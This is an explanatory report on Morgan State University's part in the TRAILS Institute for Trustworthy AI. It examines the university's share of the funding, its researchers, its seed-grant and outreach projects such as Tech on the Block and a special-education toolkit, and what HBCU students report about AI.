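# Morgan State University in the TRAILS Institute for Trustworthy AI, and the Inclusion of HBCU Communities

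## What is TRAILS, and what part does Morgan State have in it?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a US research institute formed by the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Cornell University and Morgan State University. Its researchers study when people have good reason to rely on artificial intelligence, and how people affected by AI systems can help design and govern them. Two federal agencies fund it: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards.

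Morgan State, in Baltimore, is the only historically Black college or university (HBCU) of the four. An HBCU is a US institution founded before 1964 whose principal mission was, and is, to educate Black Americans. Morgan State was founded in 1867. At the time of the TRAILS award, it offered more than 140 academic programmes and was ranked R2 ("high research") in the Carnegie classification, which sorts US universities by research activity, according to Morgan State University's *Morgan State Researchers to Collaborate in New NSF-Funded Institute*. It has since added a bachelor's degree in AI, reworked from an earlier cloud computing programme, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Morgan State University Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

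### The institute

TRAILS launched on 4 May 2023 with a $20 million award. It was one of seven new AI institutes in a round of NSF funding worth $140 million. The University of Maryland's launch announcement, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), credited the whole $20 million to NSF and listed NIST among the supporters. But NIST (2023) described the funding as a partnership between the two agencies, as TRAILS now does. The award runs from June 2023 to the end of May 2028, and the government commits the money in stages. It had committed $17.19 million by September 2025, up from $2.25 million at the start, according to HigherGov's federal award database entry, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*.

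The research falls into four areas, which TRAILS's *Research* sets out with their leaders:

- Participatory design, under Katie Shilton of Maryland, is about building and using AI in ways that fit the values and interests of a broad range of people.
- Methods and metrics, under Tom Goldstein of Maryland, covers the algorithms themselves and the measurements that let people understand how a system behaves and what it is good for.
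- Sense-making, under David Broniatowski of George Washington, is the study of how people interpret AI systems, and of whether a system's reliability, fairness and openness lead them to trust it to the right degree.
- Participatory governance, under Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington, deals with what policymakers can do to foster trust in AI and to encourage wider participation in its design.

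Besides providing funding, NIST will help develop measures, benchmarks and certification methods for qualities such as safety, fairness and privacy. The federal summary of the award also lists two areas where the work will be applied: systems that spread information, such as social media platforms, and energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous ones. The plan also calls for ethnographers to observe the institute itself and document how technical choices affect governance.

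### Three terms

Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on, which is different from AI that people happen to trust. Suppose a tenant facing eviction asks a chatbot about housing law and follows the answer because it sounds confident. The tenant trusts the chatbot, but whether it is trustworthy depends on how often its answers on housing law are right, whether anyone has checked them, and who is responsible when they are wrong. Hal Daumé III, the Maryland computer scientist who directs TRAILS, made much the same distinction at the launch. He said people "overtrust" AI systems when they count on them for things the systems cannot do, and "undertrust" them when they avoid systems that could help. On this account, the goal is for people to trust AI systems as much as the systems deserve, so a good project might well lower people's trust in a particular product.

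Morgan State has also used a looser definition. Its *The Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) Institute* defines trustworthy systems as those that users, developers and deployers "see as accountable, responsible, and unbiased". Because this definition depends on how people see a system, a biased system would meet it as long as nobody noticed the bias. Daumé's version is more useful, and the institute's stated aims are closer to it. TRAILS aims to increase trust in AI over time, and the first method it lists is new theories and algorithms that promote trustworthiness.

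Participatory design means designing a system or programme with the people it will affect, who share in the decisions. For example, a school district might want software to flag pupils at risk of failing. In participatory design, teachers, pupils and parents would help decide beforehand what "at risk" means, which records the software may use and who gets to see the flag. If the developers built it first and then asked teachers for comments, that would be consultation. Much work that involves users stops at comments. In a 2023 review listed on TRAILS's *Virginia Byrne* page, Byrne, who is at Morgan State, Priya Kumar and others examined 90 publications on designing for children's privacy and security. They found that children's part in the research was largely limited to giving feedback, and that children seldom helped to guide it.

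AI literacy is the ability to understand, use and critically judge AI systems and their effects. Writing good prompts is only one part of it. A student who knows that chatbots can invent plausible titles, and so looks up each source a chatbot suggests before citing it, has some AI literacy.

### Morgan State's role and its share of the money

Morgan State's role in TRAILS is education and community-level research. When it announced the award, the university said its team would take on community-driven projects about AI and education and study how particular groups feel about AI systems and their effect on everyday life. Daumé said the institute would "rely heavily" on Morgan State's leadership in participatory, community-based research. TRAILS describes the university's strengths as "forward-looking education modules and intense community-level study". Morgan State faculty and students work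 in all four research areas, but no one from the university leads any of them.

Descriptions of Morgan State's prominence in TRAILS differ by source. BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness*, an outside report on the launch, named Morgan State as one of three lead institutions, with Maryland and George Washington. In August 2026, TRAILS described itself as a four-university consortium that Maryland and George Washington lead together.

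The budget is consistent with the later description. Morgan State announced a subaward, the part of a grant that a lead university passes on to a partner, of nearly $1.25 million over five years. That is about 6% of the $20 million grant, or roughly $250,000 a year. An equal four-way split would have given each university $5 million, four times as much. The $1.25 million is the amount promised at the start, not what Morgan State has received or spent.

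TRAILS says it has budgeted the federal money so that no single university receives a majority, with the aim of "ensuring meaningful cross-institution collaboration". Morgan State's 6% is consistent with this rule, which limits the largest share but sets no minimum. Maryland and George Washington could each receive 45%, leaving 6% for Morgan State and 4% for Cornell, and the budget would still comply.

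By mid-2026, TRAILS's main faculty list, under *People*, had 24 professors from Maryland, 15 from George Washington, six from Morgan State and two from Cornell. Morgan State therefore had about one in eight of the professors, twice its share of the money. This comparison is limited, though, because professors on the list may not be paid from the grant.

The 6% figure is a minimum if seed grants, the institute's awards for starting new research projects, come on top of Morgan State's subaward. Faculty at all four universities could apply under the first call, TRAILS's 2023 *Call for Research Funding Proposals*. TRAILS did not explain there whether a grant to someone at Morgan State would be added to the subaward or taken out of it, and no later public statement appears to settle the point. The question matters because the first round of seed grants came to just over $1.5 million across the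 partnership, more than Morgan State's subaward for the full five years.

### The people

Virginia Byrne leads the Morgan State team and is one of the institute's co-principal investigators, the researchers who share formal responsibility for the grant. She is a higher education researcher who studies how digital technology affects the way college students learn and connect. Before TRAILS she worked mostly on online harassment, privacy and source checking. In one study she and Sarah McGrew tested 420 high school students before and after lessons on evaluating websites, and the students got better at investigating who was behind a page. In another, she and two colleagues held focus groups at an HBCU about the conflict between protecting students from online aggression and respecting their privacy. Byrne was an assistant professor in 2023. She is now a tenured associate professor and directs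 the master's programme in higher education and student affairs, according to Morgan State University's *Dr. Virginia Byrne*.

The other two original members are computer scientists. Naja Mack studies how people interact with AI and designs conversational systems and games for learning. She is still an assistant professor, and Morgan State University's *Naja Mack* also lists her as director of the Human-AI eXperience Lab and education and outreach advisor at the Center for Equitable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems (CEAMLS). CEAMLS is Morgan State's own AI centre, separate from TRAILS, and it is easy to credit one with the other's work.

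Monireh Dabaghchian works on security. Morgan State University's *Monireh Dabaghchian* describes her research on threats to connected devices, civilian drones and smart cars, and on machine-learning defences against those threats. Her work is less closely related to community research than to the autonomous systems in the federal summary. She too was an assistant professor in 2023. Morgan State University's *Faculty and Staff* now lists her as an associate professor, but the institute's own list does not show the promotion.

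The original team has stayed in place and grown. The institute's main faculty list now also includes Afiya Fredericks, Martha James and Valerie Riggs of Morgan State; James and Riggs work in teacher education. Morgan State's TRAILS page also names a looser group of 23 affiliated staff, from fields as varied as philosophy, social work-related community health and mechatronics, and 21 affiliated students, most of them undergraduates in computer science. These affiliations show interest across the campus, but not how much work each person has done.

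### Early promises

TRAILS made some fairly specific commitments involving Morgan State on an early web page, *Education & Outreach*. One was professional development for educators, from preschool teachers to those who teach adults. TRAILS described these workshops and lectures as something it already provided. Educator training has since been funded. In 2026, Morgan State University announced awards for several faculty projects, including online seminars for community college leaders.

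The most ambitious commitment was for education and computing specialists at Morgan State to lead work with educators, high school students and trainee teachers on algorithms and metrics for detecting and quantifying bias in AI systems. They were to focus on social media and educational technology that had harmed teachers and young people, particularly students of colour. TRAILS did not specify a method, but students and teachers might, for example, worry that an automated essay grader marks down African American English. Researchers could then collect pairs of essays that differ only in dialect, run both through the grader, and report the average gap in scores. The students would choose what to measure, which distinguishes participatory design from an ordinary bias audit.

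There is no public evidence that Morgan State and TRAILS produced such measures. TRAILS's *News* items on Byrne (through March 2026) and Mack (through June 2026) include none. Only two items cover Dabaghchian, one on the institute's launch and one on a $300,000 NSF grant for wireless research. The publications listed in TRAILS's *Naja Mack* are about a coding camp for schoolchildren. A small classroom exercise could have gone unreported, but researchers usually publish a finished metric and universities advertise it, so the lack of any mention is some evidence that none was produced.

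TRAILS also said it would host workshops for journalists at Morgan State's journalism school, which it called "a preeminent resource for Black journalists". Again, no announcement or report of one has surfaced, though workshops are easier to overlook than a published metric, and one may have gone ahead with little publicity. Morgan State also announced a project in which journalism students would use AI in sports reporting, but its partner was CEAMLS. The school's closest visible link to TRAILS is one affiliate, Jana Duckett, an assistant professor of strategic communication.

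## Which research projects has Morgan State joined, and how do communities take part?

Morgan State researchers have joined three of the 25 projects that TRAILS has funded with seed grants. All three are about education and pair Morgan State with the University of Maryland. Two give people outside the research team a say in the design: parents and local non-profits in a summer AI programme for children, and students in a planned public health certificate.

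### The seed grants

TRAILS has announced four rounds of seed grants. The table shows how many grants in each round named at least one researcher from each university. Fifteen of the 25 teams span two universities, so the rows add up to more than the number of grants.

| Round | Grants | Total (approx.) | George Washington | Maryland | Cornell | Morgan State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | $1.5 million | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
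| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 7 | $750,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 5 | $515,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All rounds | 25 | $3.45 million | 17 | 16 | 4 | 3 |

The first row comes from *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), published by the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). The other rows come from TRAILS's own announcements of the second round, the third (TRAILS, 2025) and the fourth, which Ventsias (2026) reported on 5 August.

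Morgan State had no one on any of the eight teams in the first round, though it had a say in choosing them because Byrne sat on the review committee. That role may have kept her from applying, but it would not explain why none of her colleagues won a grant. UMIACS described Morgan State's strength as "addressing bias and inequity in AI", yet the two grants closest to that subject went to researchers at Maryland and George Washington. One funded new measures of whether an algorithm treats people fairly, and the other funded a study of how users understand warnings that an AI system may be biased.

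Morgan State has had one project in each round since then. TRAILS gives only a range of grant sizes for each round. Going by those ranges, the three Morgan State projects received between $205,000 and $460,000 in total, or about 6% to 13% of all the seed money. Part of that presumably went to their Maryland partners.

The size of the Morgan State team does not explain its low project count. Cornell has two professors on the institute's main faculty list, compared with Morgan State's six, but Cornell researchers appear on four projects. TRAILS has not published the number of proposals from each university, so it is unclear whether Morgan State researchers seldom applied or were often rejected. Help with writing proposals might raise the number if they seldom applied, while frequent rejections would be a reason to examine the selection process.

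### AI feedback for music, art and PE teachers

Morgan State's first seed project, from September 2024, is about feedback for teachers. Martha James, Victoria Van Tassell, Valerie Riggs and Naja Mack of Morgan State work on it with Jing Liu and Wei Ai of Maryland. Its wider aim is to reduce gaps in schooling that TRAILS called "predictable by race and ZIP code". The team argued that work on good teaching concentrates on reading and mathematics, which are only part of a good education. They planned to adapt AI tools built for mathematics teachers for use in vocal music, visual arts and physical education.

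TRAILS did not name the tools, but the likely candidate is M-Powering Teachers, an app from EDSI, the education data centre that Liu directs at Maryland. The app uses machine learning to give teachers feedback on their lessons. A teacher records a lesson, speech recognition software turns the recording into text, and the system searches the text for particular teaching habits, such as building on what a pupil says. For example, if a pupil explains that two quarters make a half, a teacher could build on the idea by asking the class how they could check it, rather than replying "Good, next question". Feedback software can count how often a teacher does this. Maryland Today's *How AI Support Could Add Up to Better Math Teaching* mentions a partner company, TeachFX, whose software tracks a simpler measure, how long teachers talk before a pupil speaks.

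There is some evidence that this kind of feedback works in mathematics and science. Demszky, Liu and colleagues reported in *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* that teachers who received it questioned students better. EDSI, summarizing research by Maryland, Harvard and Stanford, also reports that teachers engaged with the feedback when it arrived by email.

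Speech recognition is harder in music and PE classes. Education Week (2023) reported that it works poorly in noisy rooms and is less accurate for people who do not speak Standard American English. Gyms are noisy, and choir rehearsals are mostly singing. The lower accuracy is a particular problem for a project about racial gaps, because the software could give its worst feedback to teachers whose pupils speak African American English.

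The tools would also have to detect different things in PE and art than in mathematics. In a mathematics lesson, a pupil's contribution is usually something the pupil says, so it appears in a transcript. In PE it may be a better throw, and in art a change to a drawing. Adapting the tools would therefore require new definitions of good teaching in each subject, and probably video. The Morgan State team's knowledge would matter most in this work. James and Riggs train teachers, and James has given a TEDx talk, listed by TRAILS, on how good physical education can help with academic disparities.

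TRAILS did not describe any role for pupils, parents or working teachers in deciding what the adapted tools should measure. The team may have involved them anyway, but the project as publicly described is the work of education experts rather than participatory design.

No adapted tool, dataset or paper from the project has been found. James and Byrne attended the institute's conference in February 2025, where Morgan State faculty took part in a research showcase, according to *Morgan State Faculty Engage in TRAILS Conference on Trustworthy AI* from NCEED, a Morgan State centre that works on educational disparities. NCEED did not report what the faculty presented. The institute's news about James up to April 2026 covers the grant, her talk and a later award, but no findings.

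### The $4.5 million mathematics grant

TRAILS has nevertheless presented a project matching this description as a success. In TRAILS (2025), deputy director David Broniatowski described a seed project that aimed to extend good teaching practice by modifying AI tools built for core subjects. He said it led to a series of further grants, ending with $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation.

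TRAILS placed that project in its "first round" of seed funding, "in the fall of 2024", but the first round was in January 2024 and had no project on school teaching. The Morgan State project won its grant in September 2024 and fits the description closely, so "first round" is probably a mistake.

Morgan State does not appear to share in the $4.5 million. *AI Analysis of Classroom Teaching Aims to Boost Math Learning* (Haroon, 2025) lists the team as Liu, Ai, Heather Hill of Harvard and Dora Demszky of Stanford. It also lists three supporting centres at Maryland, so it would be odd to omit another university, although news articles sometimes leave partners out.

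The seed grant also seems to have helped less in winning the money than TRAILS suggested. Haroon listed it as one of several earlier awards to Liu and Ai, alongside a 2023 university grant for studying equity in mathematics classes and $1.5 million from NSF for work on lesson planning. Tucker (2025), in *AI Goes to School for Math-Instruction Study*, credited the university grant with the project's initial support and did not mention TRAILS. Haroon's article came out on 3 March 2025, about six months after TRAILS announced the seed grant. Foundations often take months to decide on an award of this size, so the seed project had little time to produce anything that could have helped.

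The new project is also about mathematics, although the Morgan State team wanted to look beyond that subject. Over three years, the researchers will collect recordings from 300 teachers of grades four to eight. Educators will mark examples of good teaching in the transcripts, and the team will add lesson plans, surveys and test scores. The methods could still be useful to Morgan State. Tucker described a classroom with a swivelling camera and five microphones, and similar equipment might solve some of the recording problems in a gym. But TRAILS expects its seed projects to grow through outside funding, and in this case that funding went to the Maryland half of the team.

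### Tech on the Block

The seed project with the most community involvement began before Morgan State joined it. In August 2024, Maryland researchers and a local non-profit ran a two-week summer programme on AI called Tech on the Block. They had worked on its design every week for ten months. Rabaan and Erete reported in *Enacting Collaborative Agency through Critical AI Literacy* that 18 girls took part, all about to enter the fifth to eighth grades and most of them Black or Latina. Their parents attended orientations and two three-hour workshops.

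In one activity, the girls used Teachable Machine, a tool for training simple AI models without programming. They trained a model on example pictures of sandals and shoes, then tested it on new pictures. By changing the examples, they could see how the choice of data affected the results. If all the sandals in the examples were brown and all the shoes were white, the model might label a brown shoe as a sandal because it had learned to tell apart colours instead of footwear.

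The girls also wrote interview questions about policing, racial injustice and bias in AI, practised on each other, and then interviewed parents and other people from the community. They used the answers to revise their designs for technology that would serve their neighbourhoods, and presented the results in home-made magazines and 3D models.

Rabaan and Erete found that the girls worked out explanations together. When an AI tool produced biased results, for example, they debated the causes and questioned the training data. The study describes the sessions but had no before-and-after test or comparison group, so it can't show how much the girls learned or whether the learning lasted. The CREeD Collective, the Maryland research group behind the programme, claimed "a profound impact on everyone who was a part of it" in a recap in *Tech on the Block* (2026), but gave no measurements.

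Morgan State joined the project with the July 2025 seed grant, which funded an expanded version of the 2024 pilot. Sheena Erete, Hawra Rabaan and Tamara Clegg of Maryland lead it with Afiya Fredericks of Morgan State. According to her CV, Fredericks moved to Morgan State from the University of the District of Columbia in 2025, so any work she did on the pilot was before she joined Morgan State.

Morgan State University's *Dr. Afiya Fredericks* describes Fredericks as a developmental psychologist in the Department of Advanced Studies, Leadership, and Policy, where Byrne also works. TRAILS's *Building Trust in AI, One Block at a Time* wrongly calls her an associate professor of computer science. She studies how beliefs about intelligence affect students' motivation and teachers' behaviour. She co-authored a 2022 study which found that middle school students did better after their teachers taught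 them a "growth mindset", the belief that ability can develop. One aim of the AI programme is to foster that mindset, so she probably contributes her expertise there. Morgan State's notice of the grant, from NCEED, mostly quotes TRAILS and does not specify her tasks.

The original article about the expansion, University of Maryland College of Information's *Building Trust in AI, One Block at a Time*, sets out who was to do what:

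- Metamorphosis, a faith-oriented organisation in Prince George's County, Maryland, would recruit people for interviews and workshops, comment on the interview questions and workshop activities, and hire mentors.
- The university researchers would supply the AI expertise and the research framework, and run the interviews and workshops with their community partners.
- Parents and people who run youth programmes would give the interviews and attend the workshops, where they would help update the AI curriculum.
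- BCAUSEICAN, a non-profit that teaches technology to young people, would run the programme, and would take full ownership of it in summer 2026.

This meets the definition of participatory design better than most projects that use the term, because participants can influence what the workshops cover. If parents said they worried less about coding than about what a chatbot does with what their child types into it, for instance, the team could replace a coding session with one on privacy. The partners have less control over the research itself. They can comment on the interview questions, but the universities control the framework.

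The children's part in the design is less clear. TRAILS (2025) promised a study that would involve "youth, parents and educators", but the College of Information mentioned only parents and programme providers when it described the workshops. In the research that Byrne reviewed, children mostly gave feedback, and the same could happen in this project. But the girls in the pilot did more than give feedback, choosing their own subjects and writing their own interview questions.

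#### Why some parents were wary

Recruiting for the pilot was not easy. Mike Dickson, the pastor who speaks for Metamorphosis, told the University of Maryland College of Information that some parents worried about privacy and that there were questions such as "Are you trying to program our kids?" The research made recruiting harder because children who enrolled also became research subjects, with classroom observers and interviews, which made some parents uncomfortable.

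Erete argues that researchers have to earn trust through relationships and shared decisions. Having Metamorphosis recruit families fits this approach because they already know the organisation. But the free programme was still linked to the research. According to the 2026 enrolment page, CREeD Collective's *Tech on the Block*, each child was to complete two surveys and a group interview, and each parent or caregiver two surveys and an interview. CREeD Collective disclosed on the page that the programme was free because of a research grant.

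The condition also affects what the researchers can learn, because parents who most distrust AI, or universities, are the least likely to sign up. The project could therefore report that families came to trust the programme even though it never heard from those hardest to convince. Interviews with parents who decided against enrolling would help, and Metamorphosis may be well placed to arrange them.

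#### Summer 2026

The handover to BCAUSEICAN does not seem to have gone as planned. The programme was due to run on the University of Maryland campus from 27 July to 7 August 2026, with ethics approval and a contact address from the university. CREeD Collective listed BCAUSEICAN as one of several partners, along with Metamorphosis and researchers at Morgan State. BCAUSEICAN may also have used the curriculum in its own summer classes, but no account of that has appeared. If the handover has been delayed, that matters because it was meant to keep the programme running beyond the grant.

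Unlike in the pilot, boys could enrol, in separate classrooms from the girls, and children from Prince George's County had priority. Families were to attend two evening events with free dinner, childcare and Spanish interpretation. The planned activities included coding a language model in Scratch, a programming language for children, and writing stories with AI tools.

No results from the summer of 2026 have surfaced, including attendance figures. The planned surveys could provide the first numbers on the programme. If the children are surveyed before and after the two weeks, the results would show whether their answers changed, but without a comparison group it would be hard to attribute any change to the programme.

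### The public health certificate

Morgan State's newest seed project won its grant in August 2026 and is still only a plan. Robin Butler and Vishnu Kumar of Morgan State, with Hassanatu Blake of Maryland, will create a four-course certificate in the responsible use of AI in public health. They will plan the courses with students, other faculty and people who work in public health. The team also wants to find out how helping to plan the courses affects students' AI literacy and trust in AI, according to TRAILS.

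The courses will emphasise explainability (whether people can understand why a system gave a particular answer), fairness and accountability. Public health offers many teaching examples. For example, a health department might use an AI system trained on records of past doctor's visits to decide which neighbourhoods most need a mobile clinic. A neighbourhood with no doctors would have few visits, so the system might rate its residents as healthy. A graduate of the certificate should be able to spot that problem and know whom to tell.

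It makes sense to involve students because they will take the courses and may later use such systems at work. But the systems also affect the people public health departments serve, and TRAILS did not mention patients or residents among the designers.

The research question will be difficult to answer with a small grant. Students who volunteer to design a course on AI are probably more interested in the subject than their classmates, so they would learn more from almost any version of it. The team could isolate the effect of participation by comparing them with students who also volunteered but took the finished courses without helping to design them. TRAILS has not published the study's design, the number of students or a start date for the courses.

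### Research papers

Researchers funded by the NSF normally cite the award number in their papers, so it is possible to trace what a grant produced. No paper by Morgan State researchers that cites the TRAILS award, number 2229885, has been found. This is unsurprising for the 2025 and 2026 seed projects, because education research often takes years to publish. It is a little more surprising for the project on music, art and PE, which won its grant more than two years ago.

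A few publications nearly qualify as TRAILS research from Morgan State. TRAILS lists Byrne's review in its news, but the review came out in the institute's first year, so the research probably began before the award. The paper on the Tech on the Block pilot is by Rabaan and Erete, who are both at Maryland.

The study closest in subject is *Understanding AI Literacy Among College Students*, by Bista, Paudel and colleagues. All 14 authors are at Morgan State, and they interviewed 28 undergraduate and graduate students at one HBCU. None of them is among the six Morgan State professors on the institute's main faculty list. Morgan State announced that Krishna Bista received one of the institute's smaller awards for education projects in March 2026, but it is unclear whether TRAILS paid for any of the interviews.

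## What has Morgan State done for AI literacy, and what do HBCU students say about AI?

TRAILS supports summer camps, student research and educator training at Morgan State, including six small projects funded in March 2026. Two of the projects advertised events for that summer, but no results have surfaced from any of the six. The fullest accounts of what HBCU students think about AI are an interview study by Morgan State researchers and a survey at North Carolina A&T State University, both from outside TRAILS. Most students in both studies used AI tools, but many were unsure how the tools work or how far to rely on them.

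### The Broader Impact Awards

On 11 March 2026, TRAILS announced 11 Broader Impact Awards, grants of up to $25,000 for education and outreach. Morgan State faculty lead five of the projects and co-lead a sixth with Maryland. Morgan State has a much smaller role in the seed grants, having joined only 3 of 25 projects, but those grants are larger. The six Broader Impact Awards total at most $150,000, which is as much as a single seed project could receive in September 2024.

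Five of the six Morgan State leaders work in its School of Education and Urban Studies, according to Morgan State University's *Morgan State DASLP Faculty Receive TRAILS Awards for Trustworthy AI Projects*. The table summarises each project's plans, as described in the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*.

| Leader | Participants | Activity | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|
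| Krishna Bista | Leaders of community colleges and other higher education | Online seminars over three weeks, with participatory design exercises | A collection of tools for adopting AI responsibly |
| Virginia Byrne, with Sarah McGrew of Maryland | Middle and high school social studies teachers | Workshops where teachers help design lessons | Lessons on judging AI-generated text and media, tried out in class |
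| Martha James | Trainee teachers and their mentor teachers | A four-day joint workshop | Shared skill in judging AI's accuracy, fairness and risks |
| Valerie Riggs | Young children learning to read | Tutoring by adaptive AI software, with one educator for every four children | Measurements of reading, engagement and trust, and guidance for other schools |
| Maxim Bushuev | High school students in the Baltimore area | A summer camp on AI and business analytics | A trustworthy AI curriculum, developed alongside Maryland's TRAILS camp |
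| Elizabeth Morgan | Families of children in special education in Maryland and California | Workshops on using AI to argue for support at school | A public AI for Family Advocacy Toolkit |

Byrne and McGrew's lessons will have to go beyond the usual advice on checking websites. Students can look up who owns a website, but a chatbot's answer about the causes of the First World War may name no source. They would have to check its claims, for instance by looking for historians who make the same argument. Working with teachers should help the lessons stay in use, because teachers know which curriculum standards a lesson has to meet. The lessons are also well timed, because Maryland now requires school districts to write AI policies, according to the University of Maryland's *Maryland School Districts Face Fall Deadline to Set AI Policies*, and a district with a new policy will probably want lessons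 to go with it.

James's idea of training new teachers together with their mentors is sensible too, because mentors largely decide what happens in the classrooms where trainees practise. A trainee who has learned to check an AI-written worksheet for errors will find it easier to do so if the mentor understands why this matters. The workshop is meant to help under-resourced schools in particular.

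Riggs's project is the only one of the six with a stated plan to measure how much children learn. It uses the "science of reading", a body of research on how children learn to read that is best known for supporting phonics. The results may be hard to interpret, because any improvement in the children's reading could come from the software or from the regular attention of an adult in a group of four. Comparing them with children who get the same adult attention without the software would separate the two effects, but $25,000 may not be enough to pay for that.

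According to its title, Riggs's project aims "to Build Trust in Using AI". By Daumé's reasoning, trust should rise only if the tutor deserves it. If the software often misjudged what a child could read, teachers should rely on it less.

#### Summer 2026

Bista scheduled three 90-minute Zoom seminars for community colleges, on 28 May, 4 June and 18 June. US community colleges, which mainly offer two-year degrees, enrol more than 10.5 million students, according to STAR Scholars' *You're Invited*. The plan in March was to reach college leaders, but TRAILS's *AI Learning Labs for Community Colleges* also invited professors, students and researchers. Inviting a wider group may have raised attendance, but it would also have made it harder to design anything together in four and a half hours, since a college president and a first-year student need different things from an AI policy.

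Bushuev's camp was due to run from 22 to 26 June at Morgan State's business school. It was for students aged 14 to 18 and was free, including lunch. Students would do data projects in teams, meet people who work in technology and business, and learn about bias and privacy, according to TRAILS's *AI & Analytics Camp at Morgan State University*. Earlier programmes had reached more than 200 students and school counsellors, but the University of Maryland did not credit TRAILS with funding them.

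No attendance figures or evaluations from the seminars or the camp appear to be public, and neither does Bista's collection of tools. The other four projects have no public dates, although Morgan State University described Byrne's and Elizabeth Morgan's as summer projects. Outreach projects of this size often get no public report, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that these projects did not happen. But without one, nobody outside the projects can tell what the participants learned.

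### AI for families of children in special education

Elizabeth Morgan's project received the full $25,000, according to Morgan State University. It is about two kinds of plans that US schools write for children with disabilities.

An individualized education program (IEP) provides specialised teaching, such as speech therapy or extra reading instruction, and sets measurable goals for the year. It comes under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which covers 13 categories of disability. A 504 plan usually removes obstacles in the ordinary classroom, for example by giving a child with ADHD extra time in exams. It is named after Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, a civil rights law that protects students whose impairment substantially limits a major activity such as walking or learning.

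Parents are formal members of the team that writes an IEP. Peetz Stephens (2026) explains in *The Differences Between IEPs and 504 Plans* that the team must also include general and special education teachers, someone who can interpret test results, and a district official who can approve spending. The school must review the plan at least once a year. The rules for 504 plans are looser, and a parent and one staff member can create a plan in an informal meeting.

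Either way, much depends on how well parents can make their case. The federal Office for Civil Rights checks whether schools follow the required procedures but generally does not judge what is in a plan, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A parent who thinks an hour of speech therapy a week is too little has to persuade the school or go to a formal hearing.

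AI could help with some of this by turning a worried parent's notes into a clear email and explaining unfamiliar terms, as the Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process* points out. But privacy is a problem for the most obvious use of a chatbot, which is to upload a child's IEP and ask what is missing. CADRE, a US centre that works on special education disputes, advises parents not to enter an IEP or a child's name into AI tools. Most of these tools are not confidential, and companies may use what people type to train future systems. A good toolkit would teach parents to get help without sharing the document. For example, they could ask what support schools commonly offer a ten-year-old with dyslexia, then compare the answer with the plan themselves.

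A chatbot that confused two filing deadlines could also lead a parent to miss the shorter one. According to Peetz Stephens, families typically have a year to file a complaint about an IEP, but a complaint to the Office for Civil Rights must arrive within 180 days. CADRE suggests using AI to prepare for decisions but warns against letting it decide whether to file a complaint. The families in Morgan's workshops could test this advice on real problems, though the plans do not mention involving them in designing the toolkit.

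### Camps and student research

TRAILS has hosted summer camps for schoolchildren and research programmes for undergraduates at Maryland, George Washington and Morgan State since 2023, according to TRAILS's *Education*. Morgan State faculty were also due to teach at TRAILS's own three-week AI camp at Maryland, held in July and August 2026. Tech on the Block, the programme for younger children, is separate.

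TRAILS claims that its educational programmes reach thousands of students and educators a year, but it gives no breakdown by university or activity. In 2024–25, 38 students presented 45 research posters at three TRAILS events. Some of the students were presumably from Morgan State, though TRAILS has not published how many. The institute's Student Leadership Council has also organised five-minute research talks for graduate students, with Morgan State as one of the planned venues.

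Morgan State has a new bachelor's degree in AI, which the university links to its own investments in the field. TRAILS claims no part in that degree, though it takes some credit for a new AI master's degree at Maryland and a graduate certificate at George Washington.

### What Mack and Byrne do in other roles

Much of the AI teaching by Morgan State's TRAILS members happens outside TRAILS programmes. Naja Mack was chosen to lead a summer AI research institute at CEAMLS, the university's own AI centre, where students from any subject learn to code. She advises students to think of AI as "a teammate, not an enemy". She also helped organise codeLinc, a 24-hour programming contest meant to bring a wider range of students into technology and financial services. TRAILS lists both activities in its news, but neither is a TRAILS programme.

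Four students from Mack's Human-AI eXperience Lab won a 2026 national contest for HBCU students and $35,000, more than any Broader Impact Award. Their app, SocialSense AI, analyses a user's conversations and gives feedback to help with social anxiety. It keeps sensitive data on the user's device instead of sending it to a company's servers. The app came from Mack's lab, but TRAILS can claim some of the credit because several of the students had taken part in programmes it supported, according to its article *Team HAX Lab Wins National AI Innovation Challenge*.

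The app would also be a good case study for a class on trustworthy AI. Keeping the data on the device protects the user from a data leak at a company, but it does less to protect the other person in the conversation, who may not know that software is analysing it.

Byrne has been the most visible member of the Morgan State team on how colleges should handle AI. In a late 2024 interview with States Newsroom, reprinted as TRAILS's *College Students ‘Cautiously Curious’ About AI*, she said Morgan State lets professors set their own rules for AI. She often has her students investigate the strengths and weaknesses of popular AI tools. For instance, a class might ask a chatbot to summarise an article everyone has read, then mark what it got wrong. Byrne hoped AI would make students' work easier, but worried that it would create an "artificial expectation" of speed and polish and make young people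 feel they need a perfect LinkedIn profile and an optimised calendar.

By May 2026 she was talking more about the companies that sell AI. In an episode of a teaching podcast, Moving the Needle's *AI, Unscripted* (2026), she described AI literacy as the critical thinking needed to push back against vendors and protect students' privacy and control over their own education. This broadens the usual definition, since a person can understand a tool well and still have no say in whether a college buys it. The advice is mainly for staff, because a professor can refuse to assign a "free" app that collects student data, but a student whose grade depends on the app has little choice.

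The podcast was for college teachers, so Byrne had the right audience. The University System of Maryland's *AI, Unscripted Podcast Limited Series* (2025) names three sponsors, and TRAILS is not one of them.

### What 28 students told Bista and colleagues

The AI literacy study by Bista and colleagues is not TRAILS research either. They credit a federal grant from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration for a digital access project called MetaZone, and do not mention TRAILS. They held the interviews between March and May 2025, about a year before Bista's TRAILS award.

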